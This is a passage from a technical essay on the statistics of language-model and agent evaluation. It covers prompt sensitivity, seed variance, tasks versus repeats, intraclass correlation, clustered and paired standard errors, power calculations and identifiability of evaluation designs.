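Each figure is for the worst alteration, so a typical alteration lowers performance less. Paraphrases did little to lower any model's performance except GPT-5's. However, a language model wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have standardized the wording and made the questions easier. An evaluator who sampled only such paraphrases would miss most of the variation caused by how real users type.

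Brittlebench also attributes roughly half of the variance in most open models' results to the prompt alterations, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. It describes these shares as upper bounds because each version was run only once. Such a bound can be very loose. If wording had no effect in the 100-task example, and an evaluator ran each task once under each of many wordings, this method would still attribute 0.096/0.24, or 40%, of the variance to the prompt. The inflation is probably smaller in Brittlebench's multiple-choice tests, where the models answered with a single letter and Claude ran at temperature 0.

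Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that the latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were modestly more robust to rewording. Their measure divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompt and caps the result at 1, so random variation between runs lowers its average. An agent unaffected by wording would average about 0.97, given 130 attempts in each condition and the success rate and run-to-run variance of the 100-task example.

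Results on open-ended tasks can still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for other planets. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model in its test of wordings, scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. The highest score came from a version that asked what the creature looks like and how it lives, which is arguably a different request. An evaluator has to decide which wordings count as the same prompt before sampling them.

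Average scores seem to have become less sensitive to formatting and paraphrase since 2023, partly because graders have improved. Typos still hurt scores, at least for models from 2025.

### An agent in 432 configurations

An agent has many more settings than a prompt. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five of them together:

- information: nothing beyond the task, the name of a suitable specialist model, instructions for running it, or a full recipe
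- reasoning: none, reasoning discarded after each step, or reasoning kept
- verification: four strengths of instruction to check the answer
- time budget: 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- model: Qwen3.5 in three sizes.

These make 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The researchers ran each one five times on each of four scientific tasks, for 8,640 runs, and further experiments brought the total to 18,240. The tasks were estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognizing promoter regions in DNA, and predicting how RNA folds. Each task had a published specialist model available, and the agent had to work out whether and how to use it. For the three tasks where the specialist beats the language model alone, the score was the share of the gap between them that the agent closed.

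Among genuine attempts, meaning completed runs that beat a trivial answer by a set margin, about 54% of the variance in this score came from differences between repeats of the same configuration and 46% from differences between configurations. Wiedmann and colleagues warn that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate, so they also report the figure for all completed runs, where repeats account for about 61%. On RNA folding, the selection had the opposite effect, raising the share due to repeats from 54% to 65%. None of these figures includes the 19% of runs across the four tasks that ran out of time before submitting an answer.

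The 54% also depends on the settings the researchers chose. With the full recipe, every completed redshift run matched the specialist's score, so there was almost no run-to-run variance to explain. An experiment with other levels of information could produce a quite different percentage, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to agents in general.

The researchers ranked the factors by dividing the range of mean scores across each factor's settings by the standard deviation between repeats.

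| Factor | DNA promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information ranked first on all three tasks, and in at least 99% of resamples of the runs. But a measure based on the range favours factors whose settings are far apart, and the information settings were far apart, from no help to a full recipe. The ranking also changed when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model, Claude Sonnet 5. Time budget then ranked first on every task and information second.

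The effect of one setting often depended on another. Raising the time budget from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the smallest model's mean score by 0.07 and raised the largest model's by 0.03. Some of that drop occurred because weaker runs now had time to finish, and it disappeared when the researchers compared only configurations with at least three completed runs under every budget. The largest interaction was between information and model, on RNA folding.

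The redshift task shows the problem for prediction most clearly. Its raw score is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and negative for estimates worse than guessing the average. More time lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71 when the agent had no extra information, but raised it from −0.61 to −0.38 when the agent had instructions for running the specialist model. A predictive model that gives time the same effect in both cases must get the direction wrong in one of them.

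On the astronomy questions, the agent should have ignored the specialist, which scores 67%, compared with 97% for the language model alone. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. The full recipe, the factor that helped most elsewhere, lowered accuracy further, to 62%.

Five repeats per configuration were enough to compare factors, because each comparison averaged over many configurations, but far too few to predict a single configuration's score on the redshift task. The 95% margin of error on a configuration's mean score averaged 92% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist's on that task, compared with 13% on the two genomics tasks.

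### Does reliability rise with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues studied whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent ran 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each. The τ-bench set excluded 24 tasks with known errors. They also injected tool failures, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

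The twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers outcomes, the agent's choice and order of actions, and its use of resources. Robustness covers tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrases. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are. The overall reliability score leaves safety out because a good average could hide rare disasters.

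Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

The consistency metric explains some of this. If p̂ᵢ is the observed pass rate on task i, outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect 1, and a more capable agent that passes some of those tasks half the time gets less. The metric also depends on the number of runs. The true success probabilities in the 100-task example give 0.62, but observed rates from five repeats give 0.69 on average because they exaggerate the differences between tasks. Models with the same number of runs can still be compared. The version published at the ICML conference is the better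 one to use, because the researchers corrected a mistake in the preprint's consistency calculation.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that sampling would not contribute to the variation. The reasoning models they tested had no temperature setting and ran at the providers' defaults, so the inconsistency measured for these models includes variation from sampling.

### One model, two harnesses

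Sometimes a factor affects the result so much that an average over its settings is useless. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent must discover the rules and goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively. With no reasoning effort, it still scored 96.7%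 with the Provider Adapter.

More repeats would make each score more precise but would not remove the difference between the two scores. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The average of the two scores at maximum effort, about 81%, does not predict either one. The harness is therefore best treated as a fixed factor, with a separate prediction for each harness.

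Mixing scores from the two harnesses leads to false comparisons. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had shown the harness's effect on Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

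### Training seeds

Developers often want to know whether a training method works, which is a question about all the models the method might produce. The random seed used in training determines the starting values of the trainable weights and the order of the training data, so a different seed gives a different model. For a prediction about models trained with a given method, each trained model counts as one observation, however many times the evaluator runs it.

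Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared several training sets and methods for making models reason in Greek. Late in the project, they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or method they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

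The paper describes the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, which comes from the choice of questions, but doesn't define the ratio. The range between seeds is 2.3 times the 3.4-point margin. If that is a 95% margin, the sampling standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. The estimate of 4.4 points is also imprecise because it comes from only three models, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the range, since a variance of 0.096 per question over 1,000 questions gives a standard deviation of only 1 point.

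The low-scoring version failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others, so its lower score may come partly from formatting rather than reasoning. Other behaviour hardly changed with the seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132 to 152 words. An estimate of seed variance for one outcome may therefore not apply to others.

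If a method's accuracy varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, 500 attempts on one trained model estimate its average accuracy with a standard error of 4.6 points. Doubling the attempts reduces the standard error to 4.5 points, while dividing the original 500 among three models trained with different seeds reduces it to 2.9. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size.

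For some capabilities, even the mean and standard deviation describe performance across training seeds poorly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance can form two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. As models get larger, the share in the successful cluster changes gradually. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. If half the models have a skill and half lack it, a forecast of 50% accuracy would be wrong for nearly every model, even though it matches the average.

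*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps within training runs. It uses ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. It finds that a capability appears abruptly when a model learns which earlier parts of the text it must attend to for the task. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier systems.

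A few successful training runs are weak evidence that a method reliably produces a capability of this kind. If the method gives a model the capability with probability q, three independently trained models will all have it with probability q³, which is about 5% even when q is only 0.37. Few developers can afford to train a frontier model even three times. An evaluator with only one trained model can predict how that model will behave, but cannot measure how much another model trained the same way would differ.

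## Choosing the number of tasks and repeats

An evaluator with a limited number of runs can use them for more tasks or for more repeats of the same tasks. The better choice depends on the quantity being estimated and on how the variance divides between differences among tasks and differences among runs of the same task.

### The standard error of a mean score

Let n now be the number of tasks and T the number of repeats of each one. Write B for the between-task variance and W for the run-to-run variance. The observed pass rate on task i is its success probability pᵢ plus a chance error. A single repeat has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of T independent repeats has an error variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/T. Averaged over tasks, that is W/T. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population, pᵢ itself varies from one sampled task to the next with variance B. Each observed pass rate therefore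 has variance B + W/T around the population mean, and the average of n of them has variance

Var(mean score) = B/n + W/(nT).

In the example of 100 tasks with 5 repeats each, B is 0.144 and W is 0.096, so the two terms are 0.00144 and 0.000192. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the score of 60% has a standard error of √0.001632, or 4.0 percentage points. For benchmark accuracy the 100 tasks are fixed, so B/n drops out and the standard error is √0.000192, or 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 52% to 68% for generalized accuracy and from 57% to 63% for benchmark accuracy. (These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.)

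In the variance of the estimate, W should be divided by 500, because there were 500 runs. For generalized accuracy, B should be divided by 100, because the evaluator drew only 100 tasks. For benchmark accuracy, B should be left out. Treating the 500 outcomes as independent observations divides both B and W by 500, since 0.24 is B + W. The resulting standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, is wrong for both estimands. It would be right for 500 different tasks run once each.

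Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake by running 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking could not be statistically distinguished at the 95% level.

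Bjarnason and colleagues measured twelve standard deviations between whole runs on 500 tasks, and the results fit the W/(nT) term. Eleven of the twelve were 1.0 to 1.8 points. Squaring these as proportions and multiplying by 500 gives an average p(1 − p) of 0.05 to 0.16, below the maximum of 0.25 for independent pass-or-fail outcomes.

### More tasks or more repeats?

For a fixed total of R = nT runs, the variance is B/n + W/R. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, so the variance depends only on the number of tasks, n. The table shows the precision that 500 runs would give in the example, if the evaluator could draw as many similar tasks as needed.

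| Tasks | Repeats of each | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 12.1 points |

The rule is to use every available task once before repeating any. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same result for rewritten versions of a programming task. To estimate the mean over all versions, the best use of a run is always to test a version the agent hasn't seen. The rule also applies to the ten paraphrases of a prompt in the earlier example.

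Once every available task is in use, only repeats can reduce the variance further, and they soon stop helping. With 100 tasks, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 4.9 points after one run of each, 4.0 after five and 3.8 after an unlimited number. Zhou and colleagues express the limit as the ratio of the variance after one run of each task, (B + W)/n, to the variance after infinitely many, B/n. Repeats can therefore divide the variance by at most 1 + W/B. This limit is 1.67 in the example and was 1.34 for the typical model in their experiment, where unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Repeats helped little there because about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and the limit would probably be higher at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 common elsewhere.

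New tasks cost money, however, and a good one may cost far more than a run. If a task costs c to create and a run costs r, the evaluator has to minimize (B + W/T)/n subject to a budget of n(c + rT). The best number of repeats is then

T* = √((W/B) × (c/r)).

In the example, five repeats are optimal if a new task costs as much as about 38 runs. For the LeetCode problems, where W/B was only 0.28, a task would have to cost as much as 88 runs. The exact number of repeats matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a LeetCode task cost ten times this amount, five repeats would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best possible one. If it cost a tenth of this amount, the interval would be 9% wider.

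Lowering the temperature instead of running more repeats can increase the variance between tasks, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows. If a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below become 0. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the between-task variance to 1/4, which no number of repeats will reduce. For questions answered with a single token, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for the correct answer, which gives pᵢ without any sampling.

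### What repeats are good for

If the estimand is benchmark accuracy, repeats reduce all of the error. The standard error in the example falls from 3.1 points with one run of each task to 1.4 with five and 0.7 with twenty. It still makes sense to run every task once before repeating any. With only 100 runs, running a random half of the tasks twice would give a standard error of 4.9 points instead of 3.1, because the other half would not be run.

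The evaluator can do better by repeating some tasks more than others. If task i gets tᵢ repeats, the variance of the benchmark score is

(1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/tᵢ.

For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when tᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is called Neyman allocation. In the example, 40 tasks always pass or always fail, so repeating them does not reduce the standard error. Using all 500 runs on the other 60 would cut it from 1.4 to 1.1 points.

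The evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks those are. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses a few pilot runs of every task to decide how to allocate the rest. Because the number of later runs depends on the early results, pooling all the runs of a task can bias its estimated pass rate. Suppose the evaluator stops after two runs if they agree, and otherwise does two more. A task with a true success probability of 0.8 will then have a pooled pass rate of 0.85 on average. The design avoids this bias by averaging the pilot runs and the later runs separately, then combining the two averages with a weight chosen before the evaluation starts.

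Repeats also let the evaluator estimate W, which one run of each task can't separate from B. Without them, the evaluator in the example couldn't tell whether the standard error of the benchmark score was 3.1 points or 4.9. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses part of a fixed budget for repeats. If the evaluator doesn't have to cover every task, the paper's method skips a random selection and uses the freed budget for repeats. Skipping more tasks improves the estimate of the run-to-run variance but increases uncertainty about the skipped tasks.

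Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, and estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs of each task. An evaluator who wants both a precise mean and a measure of consistency could run every task once and a random subset several times.

### The intraclass correlation

The split between B and W is often reported as a single number, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = B/(B + W).

In the example, the ICC is 0.144/0.24, or 0.6. This is also the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 when every task always passes or always fails, and 0 when all tasks have the same success probability. It therefore limits how well the task predicts a single outcome. For generalized accuracy, the pooled variance is too small by a factor of 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, which is 3.4 in the example. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 2.2 points by √3.4 gives the correct value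 of 4.0 points.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran models 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA questions, which have three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. On FRAMES the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups. (The abstract gives a maximum of 0.71, but the results include 0.735.) On GAIA it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The table shows the GAIA results for two models with web search. We calculated the run-to-run variance from the other figures.

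| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Run-to-run variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

On Level 3, GPT-5's ICC was twice as high as GPT-4o's, and its run-to-run variance was also about twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every task, so its results could hardly vary between runs or between tasks. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could do some of the tasks and not others. The higher ICC therefore doesn't support Mustahsan and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5, which was more accurate, was also much more consistent.

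This undermines their advice that a developer replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. Suppose the system in the 100-task example improved until it passed every task with probability 0.95. Its run-to-run variance would halve, from 0.096 to 0.048, but its ICC would fall from 0.6 to zero because the tasks would no longer differ. To measure an agent's consistency, an evaluator should use W itself or pass^k.

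A separate problem, a biased variance formula, affects their estimate of how many repeats the ICC needs. Their ICC estimate kept falling as they added repeats, and they report that it settled after 8 to 16 repeats on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3. They calculate the between-task variance as the variance of the observed task means, which overstates B by W/T. The same bias appears in the example, where the observed pass rates have a variance of 0.163 and the true figure is 0.144. They notice that few repeats exaggerate the differences between questions, but their remedy is to add repeats, when subtracting W/T would correct the bias. The bias alone would produce most of the fall. The next table compares their Level 3 results with what the uncorrected formula should give on average, calculated back from their values at 64 repeats.

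| Repeats | GPT-4o, reported | GPT-4o, predicted from the bias | GPT-5, reported | GPT-5, predicted from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.631 | 0.631 |

With the correction, far fewer repeats should be enough. Zhou and colleagues applied it and used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ICC on the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs. Most of the remaining error came from having so few problems (GAIA Level 3 has only 26 questions), which more repeats can't fix.

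The correction matters even more for the difference between two models, where the between-task variance is often small. Wang tested it on 500 mathematics problems with 1,000 stored answers each, enough to know the true variances almost exactly. With five answers per problem and no correction, the estimated between-task variance of the difference was off by about 70%, even when resampling extended the sample to 2,000 problems.

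One formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* also makes the pooling mistake by dividing the total variance by the number of runs. For GPT-5 on Level 3, this would give a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. The paper reports about ±16 points, so Mustahsan and colleagues evidently used the correct method and calculated the interval from the task means.

### An ICC of 0.949

An ICC describes how well a measurement distinguishes particular things, and it can be very different when those things change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.949 for a benchmark that generates reasoning problems about made-up objects, in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. This ICC is higher than the GAIA figures, but it does not show greater stability because it measures something different.

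For GAIA, the items being compared are questions, and each measurement is one pass or failure. For DERELAB, they are 16 combinations of eight models and two kinds of reasoning problem, and each measurement is the average score on a batch of 30 conversations. Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 batches for each kind of problem, using different random seeds. The 16 combinations' average scores ranged from 47% to 93%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, while each combination's score typically varied by 3.3 points between batches. Differences between combinations therefore account for a share of the variance equal to 0.14²/(0.14² + 0.033²), or about 0.95.

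The high ICC shows that a batch of 30 conversations can distinguish a model that scores 47% from one that scores 93%, but not that it can rank models of similar ability. The five best models on the inheritance problems, in which objects take on the properties of their category, averaged between 89% and 93%. The means and standard deviations that Sadhu and colleagues publish give an ICC of only about 0.2 for those five. Anyone who reports an ICC should therefore state what is being compared and what counts as one measurement.

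### Related tasks and paired comparisons

Many of the statistical methods now recommended for language-model evaluations were already standard in other sciences and reached the field through Miller's paper. Miller aims to estimate generalized accuracy.

The formula B/n + W/(nT) assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks independently. Often they come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. A clustered standard error allows for this. Let sᵢ be the average score on task i and s̄ the overall mean. Then

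clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same group. If tasks in a group tend to be above or below average together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary figure of 0.44. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Anthropic's summary of the paper advises clustering on whatever the evaluator sampled at random, such as the passage. Repeats of the same task also form a cluster, so pooling the 500 outcomes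 in the example is the same mistake as ignoring the passages in DROP.

Both kinds of clustering can occur at once. If the 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five, and pass rates within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the variance for generalized accuracy would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error would rise from 4.0 to 6.0 points.

Most evaluations compare systems, and here Miller recommends subtracting the two systems' scores on each task and analysing the differences. If system A and system B find the same tasks hard, the shared difficulty cancels. The between-task variance of the difference is

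D = B_A + B_B − 2 × Cov(p_A, p_B),

where B_A and B_B are the between-task variances of the two systems and the last term measures how far their success probabilities rise and fall together. The run-to-run variances don't cancel, because the two systems' runs are independent, so they add up.

This makes repeats much more useful for comparing two systems than for scoring one. Suppose both systems have the variances of the running example, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Then D is 2 × 0.144 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.058, while the run-to-run variances add up to 0.192. On 100 tasks, going from one repeat to five cuts the standard error of the difference by 38%, from 5.0 to 3.1 points, but cuts the standard error of a single score by only 18%.

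Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks. In comparisons of different models on the 500 mathematics problems, the between-task part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run-to-run part. In comparisons of training checkpoints of closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. Wang therefore recommends averaging over repeats when comparing models. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion, which seems to be the opposite, mainly concerns the precision of a single model's score. Temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the run-to-run part was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and the between-task part was larger at 0.2.

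### How many tasks does a 3-point difference need?

A power calculation shows, before any money is spent, whether an evaluation is large enough to detect a difference of a given size. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the desired chance of detecting δ if it is real, which is called the power. With the conventional 5% risk and 80% power, the difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to that and solving for the number of tasks gives Miller's formula,

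n = 2.80² × (D + W_A/T_A + W_B/T_B)/δ²,

where W_A and T_A are the run-to-run variance and the number of repeats for system A, and likewise for B.

For the two systems above, D = 0.0576 and W = 0.096 for each, and the difference is 3 points, so δ = 0.03. With five repeats, the bracketed term is 0.0576 + 2 × 0.096/5 = 0.096, so the evaluation needs 7.85 × 0.096/0.0009, or about 840 tasks. The table shows how many tasks are needed with other numbers of repeats.

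| Repeats per system | Tasks needed | Runs per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 5 | 840 | 4,190 |
| 20 | 590 | 11,700 |
| Unlimited | 500 | – |

If tasks are plentiful, running each one once again requires the fewest runs. If tasks are scarce, five repeats of each reduce the number of tasks needed by more than half, but no number of repeats brings it below 500. Without pairing, the evaluation would need about 2,850 tasks even with five repeats. With five repeats, the 100-task benchmark can reliably detect only differences of at least 8.7 points.

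The result depends heavily on the correlation between the systems, which the evaluator has to estimate from earlier data. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming no run-to-run variance, a between-task variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions make D equal to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the example mistakenly uses 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. With 1/12, the answer is 727. Miller's rule of thumb that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since most evaluations have run-to-run variance.

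These figures are for generalized accuracy. If the evaluator only wants to know which system is better on the 100 tasks in the benchmark, D drops out of the formula and only the total number of runs matters. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 1,675 runs of each system, or 17 repeats of each task.

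## Checking whether the data can determine the model's parameters

Before running an evaluation, an analyst can check whether the planned runs would make the model's parameters identifiable. If two sets of parameter values predict exactly the same results, more runs of the same kind will never show which set is right.

### What repeats determine

One run per task cannot distinguish a system that passes every task with probability 0.5 from one that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, even though pass@2 is 0.75 for the first system and 0.50 for the second.

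A second run of each task would distinguish the two cases, because the two runs would disagree on half of the tasks in the first case and on none in the second. In general, T runs of each task determine only the first T moments of the distribution of success probabilities p. The k-th moment, μₖ, is the average of pᵏ over the population of tasks, so μ₁ is the mean.

To prove this, start with one task. If its repeats are independent, only the number of passes, c, carries information about p. Over the whole population, the share of tasks with c passes is

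P(c passes) = C(T, c) × average of pᶜ(1 − p)^(T−c).

Multiplying out the bracket leaves only powers of p up to the T-th, so the first T moments determine all of these shares. The shares also determine the moments, because the counting estimator of pass^k is unbiased:

μₖ = average of C(c, k)/C(T, k), for k up to T.

Two distributions with the same first T moments therefore produce the same results, even with unlimited tasks. Such a pair exists for every T. One construction uses the points j/(T+1), for j from 0 to T+1, and gives each a weight of C(T+1, j)/2ᵀ. The points with even j form one distribution, and those with odd j form the other. Their first T moments agree because the alternating sum of C(T+1, j) × jʳ over j is zero for every r up to T, but their next moments differ. With T = 1, this gives the pair of cases above. With T = 2, one distribution has a quarter of the tasks at 0 and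 the rest at 2/3, while the other has a quarter at 1 and the rest at 1/3. Pass^3 is 0.22 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

Pass^k equals μₖ, and pass@k is a combination of the first k moments, so estimating either for k above T requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the 100-task example, the first two moments are 0.60 and 0.504. Two repeats per task would leave any pass@5 from 0.71 to 0.87 possible. The lowest value comes from a system that passes 71% of tasks with probability 0.84 and never passes the rest, and the highest from one that always passes 47% of tasks and passes the rest with probability 0.24. Assuming a beta distribution, a two-parameter curve often used for probabilities, gives 0.79. That is close to the true value of 0.80, but the precision comes from the assumption, which two repeats per task could not have tested.

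A moment that is identifiable can still be weakly identified. The earlier alternative to the running example, in which 24 tasks always pass and 16 never do, has the same mean and variances but a pass@5 of 0.77. Even a test designed to distinguish these two mixtures would need about 650 tasks with three repeats each, or 210 with five, to reach 80% power. The five-repeat design uses about half as many runs in total, whereas for estimating a mean it was better to spread runs over more tasks.

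The proof also assumes that repeats are independent. If an evaluator runs all five attempts at a task in one server session, and uses a new session for each task, a bad session looks the same as a hard task, and no analysis of those runs can separate the two.

### Confounded designs

Two causes that always change together are confounded. Suppose system A runs only on hardware 1 with prompt 1 and scores 60%, while system B runs only on hardware 2 with prompt 2 and scores 68%. A simple model adds the effects:

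expected score = baseline + system effect + hardware effect + prompt effect.

The baseline is A's score on hardware 1 with prompt 1, and each effect is the change in score from switching to the second option. The design matrix has a row for each kind of run and a column for each parameter, with a 1 where the parameter contributes to that run's score.

| Run | Baseline | System B | Hardware 2 | Prompt 2 |
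|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hardware 1, prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, hardware 2, prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any that are weighted sums of the others. Here the rank is 2 and there are four parameters, so the data cannot determine them all. They determine only the baseline, 60%, and the sum of the three effects, 8 points. System B could be 8 points better than A, or it could be equal to A but have had a better prompt, or it could be worse than A but have run on much better hardware. Repeating both runs would not separate these effects, because it would only add copies of the same two rows.

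Two more kinds of run repair the design.

| Added run | Baseline | System B | Hardware 2 | Prompt 2 | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, hardware 1, prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A, hardware 1, prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

An effect is identifiable if some weighted sum of the rows has a 1 in that effect's column and zeros elsewhere. After the first addition, subtracting A's original row from B's new row gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so the system effect is identifiable. An evaluator who only wants to compare the systems doesn't need the second addition, which separates the hardware effect from the prompt effect.

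This repair works only if the effects are additive. If the effect of a prompt can depend on the system and the hardware, the eight combinations have eight separate expected scores, and the evaluator must run all eight to know them. The additive assumption can fail badly, as it did in Wiedmann and colleagues' redshift task, where extra time helped agents that had some information and hurt those that had none.

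Statistical software may not make the problem obvious. Some regression programs drop the redundant columns and print 8 points beside "system B", although that number is the sum of three effects. A program that applies the same penalty to the size of each effect will divide the 8 points into three effects of about 2.7 each, but only because of the penalty. Reports that compared GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's on another made the same mistake with two factors, the model and the harness.

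### Location, scale and sign in item response models

An item response model gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty. The two-parameter version also gives each task a slope, which controls how sharply success rises with ability:

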